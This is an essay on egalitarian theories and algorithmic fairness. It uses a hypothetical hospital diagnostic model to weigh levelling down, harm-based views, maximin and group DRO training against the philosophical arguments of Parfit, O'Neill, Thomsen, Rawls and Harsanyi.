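The hospital example shows where the line between the two kinds falls. Suppose a pluralist counts each percentage point of gap as bad as *k* extra errors. Lowering the majority's accuracy by one point closes the gap by one point and adds 90 errors, so levelling down makes things worse overall if *k* is below 90 and better overall if it is above 90. A training penalty of 100 errors per point, which gave D a better score than A in an earlier example, is therefore a Strong Egalitarian rule, even if its designer didn't intend one. A developer who adds a penalty on the gap to a model's training has to choose a fixed rate. Philosophers don't have to, and Parfit says that pluralists can only judge each case as it comes.

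O'Neill and Parfit disagree about whether pluralism answers the objection. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) considers it a decisive reply, because an egalitarian who does not always put equality first has nothing absurd to defend. Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory must also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. If someone claimed that D was better in one respect because its letter comes later in the alphabet, we would reject the claim even if the speaker agreed that A was better overall. Parfit seems right, because pluralism limits what the principle of equality can require but gives no reason to believe the principle. The dispute makes little difference to the hospital, since only a Strong Egalitarian would replace A with D.

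### Valuing equality only when somebody benefits

Conditional egalitarianism restricts premise 1 in an attempt to avoid the objection. It holds that equality is valuable in itself, but only when it benefits at least one person. On this view, closing the gap counts in favor of B, because minority patients gain from it, but not in favor of D.

Nils Holtug argues in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* (2007) that this is not a plausible escape. The hospital example suggests one reason for doubt. Imagine a model slightly better than D, with 75.1% accuracy for both groups. Compared with A, it diagnoses one more minority patient correctly and makes 1,791 more errors among majority patients. Since somebody benefits, closing the whole 20-point gap now counts in the model's favour, whereas with D it counted for nothing. It is hard to believe that one patient's diagnosis could make so much difference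 to the value of equality.

Philosophers are still trying to repair conditional egalitarianism. *Positional conditional egalitarianism* credits the original version to Andrew Mason and describes Holtug's refinement, which adds a clause about how further benefits would affect equality. The paper finds inconsistencies in that refinement and proposes another, based on impartiality.

### Equality as something the hospital owes its patients

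Some egalitarians, whom Parfit calls deontic egalitarians, do not think that inequality makes outcomes worse. They believe we should aim for equality for some other moral reason, typically that people have a right to equal shares. They object to how someone brought an inequality about, so they do not consider it unjust if nobody could have avoided it.

This is a natural way to understand a requirement of equal error rates, because a hospital chooses its model and has duties to all its patients. O'Neill quotes a principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that fits this case. When people have the same claim to a benefit from an institution that must respond to them all, the institution must give them the same level of benefit unless it has a special justification. Someone who defends equal error rates on this basis objects that the hospital fails to treat its patients as equals by using A,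 and does not have to say that D is a better outcome.

But a duty to equalise error rates can still lead the hospital to choose model D. O'Neill points out that the objection is easy to restate for deontic views: it seems absurd that we could have a reason to bring about equality even when doing so makes everybody worse off. If A and D are the only models available, a plain duty to equalise gives the hospital a reason to add 1,800 errors that help no one.

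Parfit describes a narrower duty that avoids this result. Under it, people who are worse off through no fault of their own may have a claim to be raised to the others' level, but not to have the others brought down. Although O'Neill thinks this hardly counts as egalitarian, it suits a hospital better than a duty to equalise, because patients want their diagnoses to be correct. A hospital that cannot do better for its minority patients also seems to have the special justification that Scanlon's principle allows.

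Under the narrower duty, the size of the gap matters less than how much of it the hospital could have closed by serving the minority better. If E is available, a hospital that uses A fails to prevent 50 minority errors. If the gap exists because one group's outcomes are noisier and no model could predict them better, it wrongs nobody, unless the hospital could have collected better data.

### Stigma and domination

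O'Neill doubts that numerical equality has any value in itself. He thinks inequality is bad because of what it does to relations between people. It marks some as inferior and lets others dominate them, which weakens their self-respect and encourages servility. He calls this view non-intrinsic egalitarianism.

On this view, levelling down can do some good if it changes how people live together. O'Neill compares a society divided by class, where half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 150, with a classless society where everyone has 99. He thinks the classless society could be better in one respect, even though everyone in it is worse off overall. But he also imagines a society where everyone is at 75 because two groups take turns oppressing each other. He sees no gain of any kind there, because domination is as bad as before even though people are equally well off.

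D resembles this last case more than the classless society. Patients see their own diagnoses but rarely learn how accurate the model is for their group, and D does not change who has power in the hospital or whom its staff respect. Minority patients who found out that the model worked better for others might well feel that they counted for less, but they would have little reason to feel more respected if the hospital closed the gap by misdiagnosing more majority patients.

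Levelling down can even deepen the insult, as some court cases discussed by Mittelstadt and colleagues show. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the closure stand. Black and white residents now had equal access, since nobody had a public pool, but the city had shown that it preferred having no pools to letting everyone share them. In another case, a student sued after being kept out of an honour society because of her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. She won, and the school district responded by cancelling the ceremony and leaving the programme.

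Mittelstadt and colleagues give four reasons for rejecting levelling down in machine learning:

- It needlessly harms the better-served groups where performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine.
- It shows a lack of equal concern, can stigmatise people and weakens solidarity.
- It falls short of what equality law and fairness research are meant to achieve, and wastes the current interest in fair algorithms.
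- It fails by the standards of many theories of justice, including pluralist egalitarianism.

The first reason is the strongest and enough to rule out D unless something else outweighs 1,800 errors. The second depends on what people know. Jackson closed its pools in public, but Mittelstadt and colleagues say that most levelling down in machine learning is unintentional and invisible. A hidden change can hardly stigmatise anyone until someone discovers it. The third is plausible because a hospital that can report a gap of zero has less incentive to pay for E. The fourth needs a qualification, because a telic pluralist rejects D overall but still finds something good in it.

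### Levelling down as pressure for change

Mittelstadt and colleagues also describe a case in which levelling down may have served a good purpose. During a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the state's marriage law. Same-sex couples still could not get licences, and now other couples could not either. But the legal scholar Deborah Brake, whom they quote, explains that the county meant this as a temporary step towards marriage for all, and that gay and lesbian residents understood it that way.

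A developer could try something similar by lowering a model's accuracy for the better-served group, so that nobody has an accurate model to deploy until there is one that works acceptably for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest this would cost a company money if the better-served group included most of its customers or had the most money and political power.

Such pressure could exist only under fairly demanding conditions. Someone who can pay for a better model must notice the loss and know why it happened. If D came from a penalty hidden in its training, the hospital would probably think it had bought a bad model. The data must also be able to support a better model, and there must be no less harmful way to apply the same pressure. A developer could refuse to release A, which would misdiagnose nobody, although patients would then depend on doctors who might do worse than A. The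 marriage case was easier in this respect, because most couples can marry a few months later, while a patient with an undetected cancer may not be able to wait.

Suppose that using D for a while persuaded the hospital to buy E, and that it would otherwise have used A forever. Compared with A, D makes 1,800 more errors per 10,000 patients, and E makes 50 fewer. If the hospital used D for just 10,000 patients, it would have to use E for 360,000 to prevent as many errors as D had caused. That number would be smaller if errors in minority patients counted for more. But the justification for using D would then be the benefit to future minority patients, and equality under D would only be a means to it.

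### What equality adds to the case for B and C

The levelling-down objection gives no reason to reject a move from A to B, because minority patients gain from it and premise 3 is false. Every kind of egalitarian discussed here can find something in B's favour. Whether that justifies 180 more errors among majority patients depends on how much equality counts.

Suppose again that each point of gap is as bad as *k* errors. B reduces the gap from 20 points to 8 and adds 80 errors, so it is better than A if *k* is more than about 7. C eliminates the gap but makes 620 more errors than B, so it is better than B only if *k* is more than 77.5. Anyone who chooses C on these grounds is close to the rate of 90 at which levelling down itself becomes an improvement. If E is available, B is the best choice when *k* is between about 19 and 77.5. A Moderate Egalitarian could hold any of these values.

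However, part of this support for B is open to the same objection as D. B narrows the gap by 12 points, 10 from the minority's gain and 2 from the majority's loss, and a telic egalitarian has to count all 12 in B's favour. A model with 95% accuracy for the majority and 85% for the minority would have a larger gap than B. A telic egalitarian would therefore have to consider B better in one respect, although it makes 180 more errors than this model and diagnoses neither group more accurately.

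The problem is much greater for C. Moving from B to C closes the remaining 8 points, but 7 of them come from making diagnosis worse for majority patients and only 1 from making it better for minority patients. An egalitarian who finds the levelling-down objection convincing could count only the points that come from the minority's gain. They would then have 10 points to weigh against the 180 majority errors added by moving from A to B, but only 1 point to weigh against the 630 added by moving from B to C. They would also be valuing benefits to the worse-served group and giving no weight to the gap itself, which is close to prioritarianism, the view Parfit offers as an alternative to equality.

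## From accuracy to harm and benefit

So far the hospital's models have differed only in how many errors they make in each group. But patients value accuracy because it helps them recover from the diseases they have and avoid treatment for those they don't. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, describes theories of distributive justice as accounts of how a society should divide benefits and harms, typically among individuals. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of these benefits and harms, and a poor one when some errors are much worse than others.

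### A value for each outcome

A model that gives a yes-or-no answer can produce four outcomes. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, assign each of them a value for the person concerned. For the hospital, the table looks like this:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | Value of a detected disease | Value of a false alarm |
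| Model clears the patient | Value of a missed disease | Value of a correct all-clear |

A group's average benefit is the sum of the values of the four outcomes, each multiplied by the share of the group that gets it. This equals accuracy when both correct answers are worth 1 and both errors are worth 0.

Other common fairness measures value outcomes differently. Comparing loan approval rates between groups gives every loan a value of 1 and every refusal a value of 0, as if a loan were equally good for a borrower who repays it and one who defaults. Comparing recall averages only over people who have the disease, as if the effects on everyone else didn't matter.

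Baumann and colleagues use a fictitious cancer drug to show how equalising treatment rates can harm patients. The drug cures everyone but gives some patients severe side effects. Over one year, an untreated patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life, a patient who is cured but has side effects loses 0.8, and a patient who is cured without side effects loses none. The drug is therefore worth taking only for patients with a better than even chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital treats exactly those patients. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects, because the clinical trials did not represent them well, so fewer of them get the drug. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat more minority patients, whom the drug would probably harm, or fewer majority patients, whom it would probably help. If the hospital did some of each, both groups would probably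 be worse off.

Someone has to choose the values, and decision makers may not want the same things as the people they decide about. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) proposes asking both. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives the lender and the applicants separate tables of values and applies them to German credit data. Lending rules that offered the best combinations of accuracy and equal recall often did poorly on the lender's expected profit and the benefit to applicants. With a separate threshold for each group, a lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit while aiming to benefit the worse-off group, but kept less than 75% when it eliminated the gap in benefit.

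### Models A and B when a missed disease is worse

Suppose that a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed disease as ten, and that a tenth of each group has the disease, which is 900 majority patients and 100 minority patients. The accuracy figures for A and B do not show how many of the errors are missed diseases, so the table assumes one split between missed diseases and false alarms for A and three for B, all consistent with those figures.

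| Model | Majority: missed/false alarms | Minority: missed/false alarms | Majority harm | Minority harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90/360 | 40/210 | 1,260 | 610 | 1,870 |
| B1 | 90/540 | 20/130 | 1,440 | 330 | 1,770 |
| B2 | 60/570 | 20/130 | 1,170 | 330 | 1,500 |
| B3 | 110/520 | 60/90 | 1,620 | 690 | 2,310 |

Moving from A to any of the three versions of B transfers the same number of errors between the groups, but the effect on harm differs considerably among the versions.

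Moving to B1 is still a transfer, but total harm falls by 100 units because the majority's extra errors are all false alarms, while the minority has 20 fewer missed diseases. Someone who rejected B because it makes more errors in total would have to accept B1, as long as a missed disease is more than five times as bad as a false alarm.

B2 is better for both groups. Majority patients get 210 more false alarms but 30 fewer missed diseases, so they are better off on average even though the model is less accurate for them.

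B3 leaves both groups worse off, even though it raises worst-group accuracy from 75% to 85%. It raises accuracy for the minority by flagging fewer minority patients, which avoids 120 false alarms but misses 20 more cases of disease. A floor on recall could have ruled B3 out, because minority recall falls from 60% under A to 40% under B3.

These verdicts depend on treating a missed disease as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the disease progresses slowly and the treatment is harsh, the ratio might be less than six to one, and B3 would be better than A for minority patients after all.

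### Rules that favour people with lower chances

The same values determine how likely a disease has to be before a model should flag a patient. If a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a patient does less expected harm than clearing them whenever their chance of having the disease is above 1 in 11. A model designed for accuracy flags only patients whose chance is above 1 in 2.

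Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use Baumann and colleagues' table to study which decision rules offer the best trade-offs between the decision maker's average benefit and fairness. They measure fairness by a score calculated from the groups' average benefits, such as the gap between them or the benefit to the worse-off group. They consider every possible rule, including rules that use group membership, and prove that the best ones all compare each person's probability of the relevant outcome, such as having a disease or repaying a loan, with a threshold set for that person's group.

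The proof works by adjusting decisions in pairs. Suppose a bank lends to some members of a group with a 60% chance of repaying and refuses others with an 80% chance, and a loan is worth the same to all of them. Swapping some of these decisions raises the bank's profit without changing the group's average benefit or the fairness score, so the original rule was not among the best. Wilms and Heitz show that such an adjustment is always possible unless the rule is already a threshold.

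A model that is forbidden to use group membership can still come close to applying a separate threshold to each group, because other features can reveal much of the same information. Wilms and Heitz found that an existing training method did this on census income data.

More surprisingly, some of the best rules favour people with lower chances. In one example, treatment is worth +1 to a sick patient and −1 to a healthy one, while the hospital gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one. The average chance of disease is 45% in one group and 62.5% in the other, so treatment does more good in the higher-risk group. If the hospital wants to close this gap in benefit while giving up as little of its own gain as possible, it should treat members of the higher-risk group only if their chance of disease is *below* a threshold.

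The reason is that turning away the patients most likely to be sick reduces the group's average benefit with the least loss to the hospital. Refusing a patient with a 90% chance of disease lowers that average eight times as much as refusing one with a 55% chance, but the hospital's loss is only about 2.6 times as large. This is levelling down, and it harms the patients who most need treatment. A hospital that wanted to help the lower-risk group would have no reason to turn these patients away, because it could adjust the lower-risk group's threshold and leave the other group's unchanged.

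Such rules can be optimal when a decision helps some people and harms others. But if the fairness score compares only the share of each group that gets a positive decision, the best rules always favour people with higher chances. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) reports a related result that, under a wide range of fairness constraints, optimising can unavoidably lead to choosing less qualified people. An auditor who saw only the group averages would not notice that this had happened.

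Wilms and Heitz's theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to a rule that must equalise both recall and false positive rates. It also seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that partly random decisions gave better trade-offs than fixed thresholds when the aim was equality. But the fixed thresholds in that comparison always favoured people with higher chances, which may explain the difference.

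### Diagnoses and university places

Whether lowering accuracy for the majority helps anyone else depends on what the model is used to distribute. Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* compares diagnosis, parole and university admission. In diagnosis, either kind of error is bad for the patient. In parole decisions, a high-risk score is bad for the prisoner even if it is correct, and a mistaken low-risk score is good for the prisoner. In both diagnosis and parole, though, what one person gets does not depend on how the model classifies anyone else.

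University admission is different. If a model ranks applicants for 100 places, moving one applicant up moves another down, and 100 people get in however good the ranking is. Thomsen calls the applicants' predicted potential a positional good, meaning its value to one person depends on how much others have.

This changes how we should count a majority loss. An extra misdiagnosis in the majority is a new harm, and nobody gains from the misdiagnosis itself. But if a university fills every place and ten majority applicants lose theirs under a new ranking, ten other people get in. The loss is just as bad for the ten who bear it, but the number of rejected applicants stays the same, so the overall effect depends on how much a place is worth to each person.

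On the other hand, improvements that leave nobody worse off are harder to find. Model E corrects 50 errors among minority patients without harming any majority patients on balance. But if a better admissions model correctly rated 50 minority applicants whom the old one had underrated, each one admitted as a result would take a place from someone else.

Job applicants don't always compete with each other, because some employers hire anyone above a certain standard. Even a diagnosis can affect other patients if the hospital is short of scanners, because a false alarm for one patient may delay another's scan.

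### Harm instead of equal rates

Thomsen uses these cases to argue that when a model has unequal effects on groups without using group membership, this is bad because of the harm it does, and that unequal rates are not bad in themselves.

The argument also extends the levelling-down objection to measures other than accuracy. Suppose tumours are malignant in 50% of majority patients and 20% of minority patients. A perfect model would diagnose malignancy at different rates in the two groups, and a hospital could equalise the rates only by misdiagnosing people. Or suppose untreated tumours kill majority patients but not minority patients. Giving both groups the same mix of errors could then mean missing more of the fatal tumours, with no benefit to the minority.

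Thomsen's view also explains why people care about different measures in different settings. Patients want as few errors as possible, because both kinds hurt them. Prisoners seeking parole care more about which kind of error the model makes. Both groups want to avoid the outcomes that are bad for them, though their preferences seem to conflict if we look only at rates.

On this view, whether a gap in accuracy is harmful depends on the alternatives. If better training could improve accuracy for the minority without lowering it for the majority, using the current model harms minority patients. If nothing could improve accuracy for the minority, being misdiagnosed is still bad for these patients, but the unequal treatment has not caused additional harm.

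The difficult case is one where the minority can gain only if the majority loses. Many people would object to nearly all the bad outcomes falling on a minority, even if retraining the model would only change who gets them and the total harm seemed the same. Thomsen argues that the total may differ, because the same outcome often hurts some people more than others. Past discrimination has left many minority groups more vulnerable, and Gupta and colleagues note that qualified applicants from poorer groups may have fewer alternatives if a lender rejects them. Unequal treatment can also cause further harm if people find out about it. A hospital that used a good model for majority patients and flipped a coin for minority patients would humiliate the minority patients as well as misdiagnosing them.

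If both kinds of error are equally bad, on this view B is better than A only if an error does more than 1.8 times as much harm to a minority patient as to a majority patient. That could be true if minority patients rarely get a second opinion. But if errors hurt both groups equally and nobody knows about the gap, minimising harm favours A, even though it misdiagnoses minority patients five times as often. Thomsen does not claim that harm is the only thing that matters. The argument is a convincing case against pursuing equal rates for their own sake, but it leaves open whether a fair distribution of harm matters as well as the total.

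### Low accuracy and disadvantage in life

The group with the lowest accuracy may be well off in other ways. In the census income data that Martinez and colleagues used, that group was men, and it would be odd to defend raising their accuracy slightly by lowering women's as help for the disadvantaged.

Thomsen points out that egalitarians usually care about how people's whole lives go, which accuracy often does not reflect. A requirement of equal accuracy also gives as much reason to lower accuracy for a poor group as for a rich one. If the hospital's minority consisted of wealthy visitors with private doctors to catch its mistakes, moving from A to B would benefit them and harm poorer people. Low accuracy therefore does not by itself identify the people Rawls called the least advantaged.

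Hertweck and colleagues give error rates a more limited role. In their view, a theory of justice describes what each person should get, and since no real system achieves this perfectly, group measures can show whether some groups are unfairly affected by the shortfalls. A gap in error rates is then a reason to investigate, and what the hospital should do may depend on the cause. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) discusses the idea that the obligation to reduce a gap is stronger when it results from structural injustice than when it has a morally neutral cause, such as differences in lifestyle.

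### Labels that record past discrimination

Developers measure accuracy by comparing a model's answers with labels, the recorded outcomes they treat as correct. If past discrimination affected the labels, the measured accuracy will be wrong too.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a case that Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019. A widely used algorithm was meant to identify patients with high health needs, but it used healthcare costs as a proxy for need. Patients with poor access to care can cost less than equally sick patients with good access, and fewer Black patients received the support they needed. Such an algorithm can predict costs very accurately and still fail to identify patients with high needs.

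Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 1,000 minority patients have the disease, but doctors diagnosed only 60 and recorded the other 40 as healthy. A model that reproduces the records perfectly has a measured accuracy of 100% and misses 40 sick patients. A model that finds all 100 has a measured accuracy of 96%, because the records make 40 correct diagnoses look like false alarms.

A measured loss of accuracy for the majority can be misleading in the same way. If the labels are based on healthcare costs, a moderately ill majority patient with easy access to care may be labelled high-need. A model that ranks patients by illness will appear to be wrong when it places this patient lower. The patient may well lose a place in the support programme to someone who is sicker.

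Some of the 180 errors that B adds in the majority could therefore be correct answers marked as errors because the records are wrong. Some of B's 100 apparent corrections in the minority could also be new errors that match wrong records. To find out, the hospital would need an independent check, such as follow-up examinations that include patients whom doctors had recorded as healthy. Independent checks are harder in policing. As Thomsen notes, discriminatory patrols can make a neighbourhood look more criminal than it is, because police record more crime where they patrol more.

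### Effects after deployment

A model's decisions can also change the people it will assess later. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study this with a mathematical model of lending, based on the following assumptions:

- Each applicant has a single credit score, and within each group a higher score means a higher chance of repaying.
- The score rises or stays the same after a repaid loan, and falls or stays the same after a default or a rejection.
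- The chance of repaying at a given score does not change, and the lender applies the same group thresholds once more to the new scores.

The lender chooses its thresholds before any scores change, by minimising

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ is the weight on fairness, from 0 to 1. Egalitarian unfairness is the difference between the two groups' losses. Rawlsian unfairness is the loss of the worse-off group. In the simulations, a group's loss is its rejection rate.

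With Rawlsian fairness, giving more weight to fairness never lowers either group's acceptance rate. The lender would just break even on some applicants from the disadvantaged group. If accepting them leaves them, on average, in a state less costly to the lender than rejecting them would, then ignoring fairness, or giving it very little weight, is a mistake even for the lender. In that case, some fairer policy will be at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for at least one. The lender recovers the initial cost of fairness because applicants who repay become better customers.

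Egalitarian fairness can also close the gap by rejecting more applicants from the advantaged group, so it needs further conditions. The lender must gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged group.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit scores, which range from 300 to 850. Of the applicants, 12% were Black and 88% white, and Black applicants had lower scores on average. Repaying a loan raised an applicant's score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150, and being rejected lowered it by 50. Rawlsian fairness lowered the lending threshold for Black applicants and left the one for white applicants almost unchanged at around 600. Every fairness weight below about 0.19 was worse than some higher weight. Under egalitarian fairness, a weight of about 0.4 raised the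 threshold for white applicants to 700, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness. The Rawlsian policy thus helped Black applicants while barely harming white applicants, whereas the egalitarian policy partly levelled down.

These results depend on how much a repaid loan raises the borrower's score. When the gain was 37.5 points, the range of weights that were too low shrank to those below 0.09, and when it was 150 points, the range grew to those below 0.27. Counting every acceptance as a benefit also overstates how much the lender helps. If repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, a borrower needs a two-in-three chance of repaying for the loan to raise their score on average. The lender breaks even at five in six, so it can lower its threshold somewhat and still help the people it newly accepts, but accepting people with less than a two-in-three chance would lower their scores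 on average.

The result can also mislead a lender that judges itself by accuracy. In another simulation, repayment and rejection left credit scores unchanged, and default lowered them by 150 points. As the weight on fairness increased, the lender accepted more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average chance of repaying future loans fell. But the lender's accuracy improved, because the loans had damaged these applicants' credit so badly that more of its later rejections were correct.

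## Maximin and what Rawls's theory supports

A lender that cared only about the Rawlsian measure in the lending simulations would be following maximin. Maximin requires the hospital to choose C over B, although this adds 630 majority errors to prevent 10 minority ones. The result raises the questions of whether such a rule can be right and whether it follows from Rawls's theory.

### The rule and its tie-breaker

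Write a_g(m) for the accuracy of model m in group g. Maximin chooses the model with the highest value of

min_g a_g(m),

which is the accuracy for whichever group that model serves worst. The values are 75 for A, 85 for B, 86 for C, 75 for D and 80 for E.

Leximin breaks the tie between A and D. It lists each model's group accuracies from lowest to highest, compares the lowest figures, and moves on to the next figures only if the lowest are equal. A's list is (75, 95) and D's is (75, 75), so A ranks higher because its second figure is higher. The full ranking is C, B, E, A, D.

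Neither rule depends on how many patients a group has or how much the better-served group loses. A model with 85.1% accuracy for both groups would also rank above B, although it would prevent one error among minority patients and add 711 among majority patients.

### Training for the worst-served group

Sagawa and colleagues built maximin into a training method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It looks for the model θ that minimises

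max_g R_g(θ),

where R_g(θ) is group g's risk on the training cases. (The minimax model of Martinez and colleagues has the same aim but must also be on the Pareto frontier.) Every training case needs a group label, but the finished model works without one.

To find such a model, group DRO gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and solves

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g R_g(θ).

This is the same problem, because for any given model the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Training repeats four steps:

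1. Draw a case from one of the groups and calculate the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the case, in proportion to the group's new weight.

In practice, developers work with small batches. *AIA$^{2}$* (2026) describes the method as raising the weights of the groups with higher loss in the batch, then training the model on the reweighted loss. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.1 and 0.5, and η is 1. The multipliers are about 1.11 and 1.65, so the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60.

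Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of the method, which trained only on the worst group at each step, was unstable. They proved that a version with gradual updates converges when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. This version took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

The hospital example shows roughly how these updates lead to C. Under B, the minority's error rate is 15% and the majority's is 7%, so the minority's weight keeps growing. Once it passes seven-eighths, C has a lower weighted error rate than B. At that weight, an error on one minority patient counts as much as errors on 63 majority patients. Under C, both groups have an error rate of 14%, so the weights stop changing.

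Developers could try to find the right weights in advance and keep them fixed. Sagawa and colleagues show that suitable fixed weights exist when the loss is convex but may not exist for neural networks. In their counterexample with two data points, the maximin model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

### What the method gains and costs

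Group DRO does little for a network that already fits all its training cases. On CelebA, with standard settings, its worst-group accuracy on new images was 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty that stops the network from fitting every training case. With the penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% in the worst group and 93.5% on average, while ordinary training reached 37.8% and 95.8%.

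In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training, using hospital records and a registry of heart patients. They took results for chest X-rays from an earlier benchmark. The table shows these figures beside the best results from Sagawa and colleagues, who tuned both kinds of training.

| Data | Source | Ordinary training, worst group/average (%) | Group DRO, worst group/average (%) |
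|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs (CelebA) | Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8/94.9 | 88.9/92.9 |
| Pairs of sentences (MultiNLI) | Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4/82.8 | 77.7/81.4 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Gourabathina and colleagues | 41.7/88.6 | 74.5/78.9 |
| Intensive care records (MIMIC-IV) | Gourabathina and colleagues | 72.1/80.0 | 76.2/79.3 |
| Heart patients (GRACE) | Gourabathina and colleagues | 93.3/95.1 | 90.8/94.0 |

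The loss in average accuracy varies widely. On the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose by 32.8 points and average accuracy fell by 9.7, while on the intensive care records the worst group gained 4.1 points and the average fell by 0.7. On the heart data, both worst-group and average accuracy fell. But accuracy is a poor measure there, because in a related test a model trained the ordinary way detected only about 2% of the true cases and was right mostly because it predicted that nearly everyone was free of the condition.

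Some of the loss in accuracy was also avoidable. Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method that makes a small correction to an ordinary model in the directions where its errors cluster. On all three medical datasets, the method had higher worst-group and average accuracy than group DRO.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO under harder conditions. Most of their tasks had only 800 training images, with eight in each of the smallest groups, and they applied group DRO to networks that had already been trained in the ordinary way. Worst-group accuracy rose in eight of nine tests. The average across the four groups rose in all nine, but this average gives each group equal weight regardless of its size.

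In one test, the network had to tell whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background indicated the correct answer in 98% of the training images. After ordinary training, the network was almost perfect for the two large groups and almost always wrong for the two small ones. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%, which is about the level of guessing. It also raised the average across groups from 51.1% to 61.3%, so accuracy in the two large groups must have fallen to about 72% or less on average.

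Other studies found gains without an overall loss. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) used a version of group DRO that keeps the weights from concentrating on one group. It trained a model to diagnose disease from CT scans and measured F1, a score that combines recall with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. Compared with a method that focuses on hard cases, F1 rose from 0.795 to 0.809 for men and from 0.758 to 0.822 for women. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested an income-prediction model on a different population from the one it was trained on. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 56% and average accuracy from 55% to 70%. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that standard group DRO lowered loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning for a 70-billion-parameter language model, although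 the paper's own variant lowered it much further.

Developers often do not need to apply maximin in full. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) gradually increased the emphasis on the worst-performing group. That group's results generally improved, but the gains levelled off at a modest level of emphasis, while overall error stayed fairly stable.

The method also depends on choosing the right groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) constructed tasks in which a shortcut worked better for one group than another. In chest X-rays, for example, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other. A network that relies on the pacemaker will perform unequally for men and women, even though sex is not the cause. After training 306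 models with group DRO and three other methods, the researchers found that some groupings gave worse results than no correction at all, and that a gap between two groups was not a good enough reason to train on those groups.

Maximin training does not protect a group that nobody has labelled. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that when a group is left out, maximin training can be either no better than ordinary training or worse for that group. Adding more groups does not fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues note that too many groups can badly reduce performance, and the "worst group" may be little more than a collection of misclassified cases.

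### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a review of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In one example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires taking the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the other job would be.

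Harsanyi's moral examples have the same structure. In one, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia but only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Maximin requires giving the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thinks it should go to the patient it would help more. He objects that maximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority, even when that person has almost nothing at stake and everyone else has a great deal.

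C is a case of this kind. Compared with B, it lowers a minority patient's risk of misdiagnosis by one percentage point and raises a majority patient's by seven, and there are nine times as many majority patients. As a result, C spares 10 minority patients an error and misdiagnoses 630 more majority patients. Unlike in Harsanyi's examples, the benefit to the minority is not trivial, because each patient spared avoids a harm as serious as the one each additional misdiagnosed patient suffers. But C is hard to accept for anyone who thinks numbers matter at all, because it harms 63 majority patients for every minority patient it spares.

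Rawls warns that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, as every theory probably is. Harsanyi agrees that this is a fair defence of a theory's details, but says it does not help when the counterexample is to the theory's basic principle. That seems right for C too, because the rule requires exactly this exchange and no adjustment of its details would remove it.

### Rawls's replies and model C

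In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the first that do not rely on the second. This answers the objection based on the flight to Chicago, which concerns only one person's gamble, but not the one based on the antibiotic, which concerns distribution.

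Rawls has a different answer for that case. He says in the same article that the standard is meant for society's institutions as a whole, not for small-scale situations such as how a doctor should treat patients. This protects his theory from the antibiotic example, but it also puts a hospital's choice of model outside the theory, so someone who gives this reply cannot also use Rawls to defend C. In an addendum to his review, Harsanyi accepts maximin as a useful approximation in the theory of taxation, though not as a fundamental moral principle.

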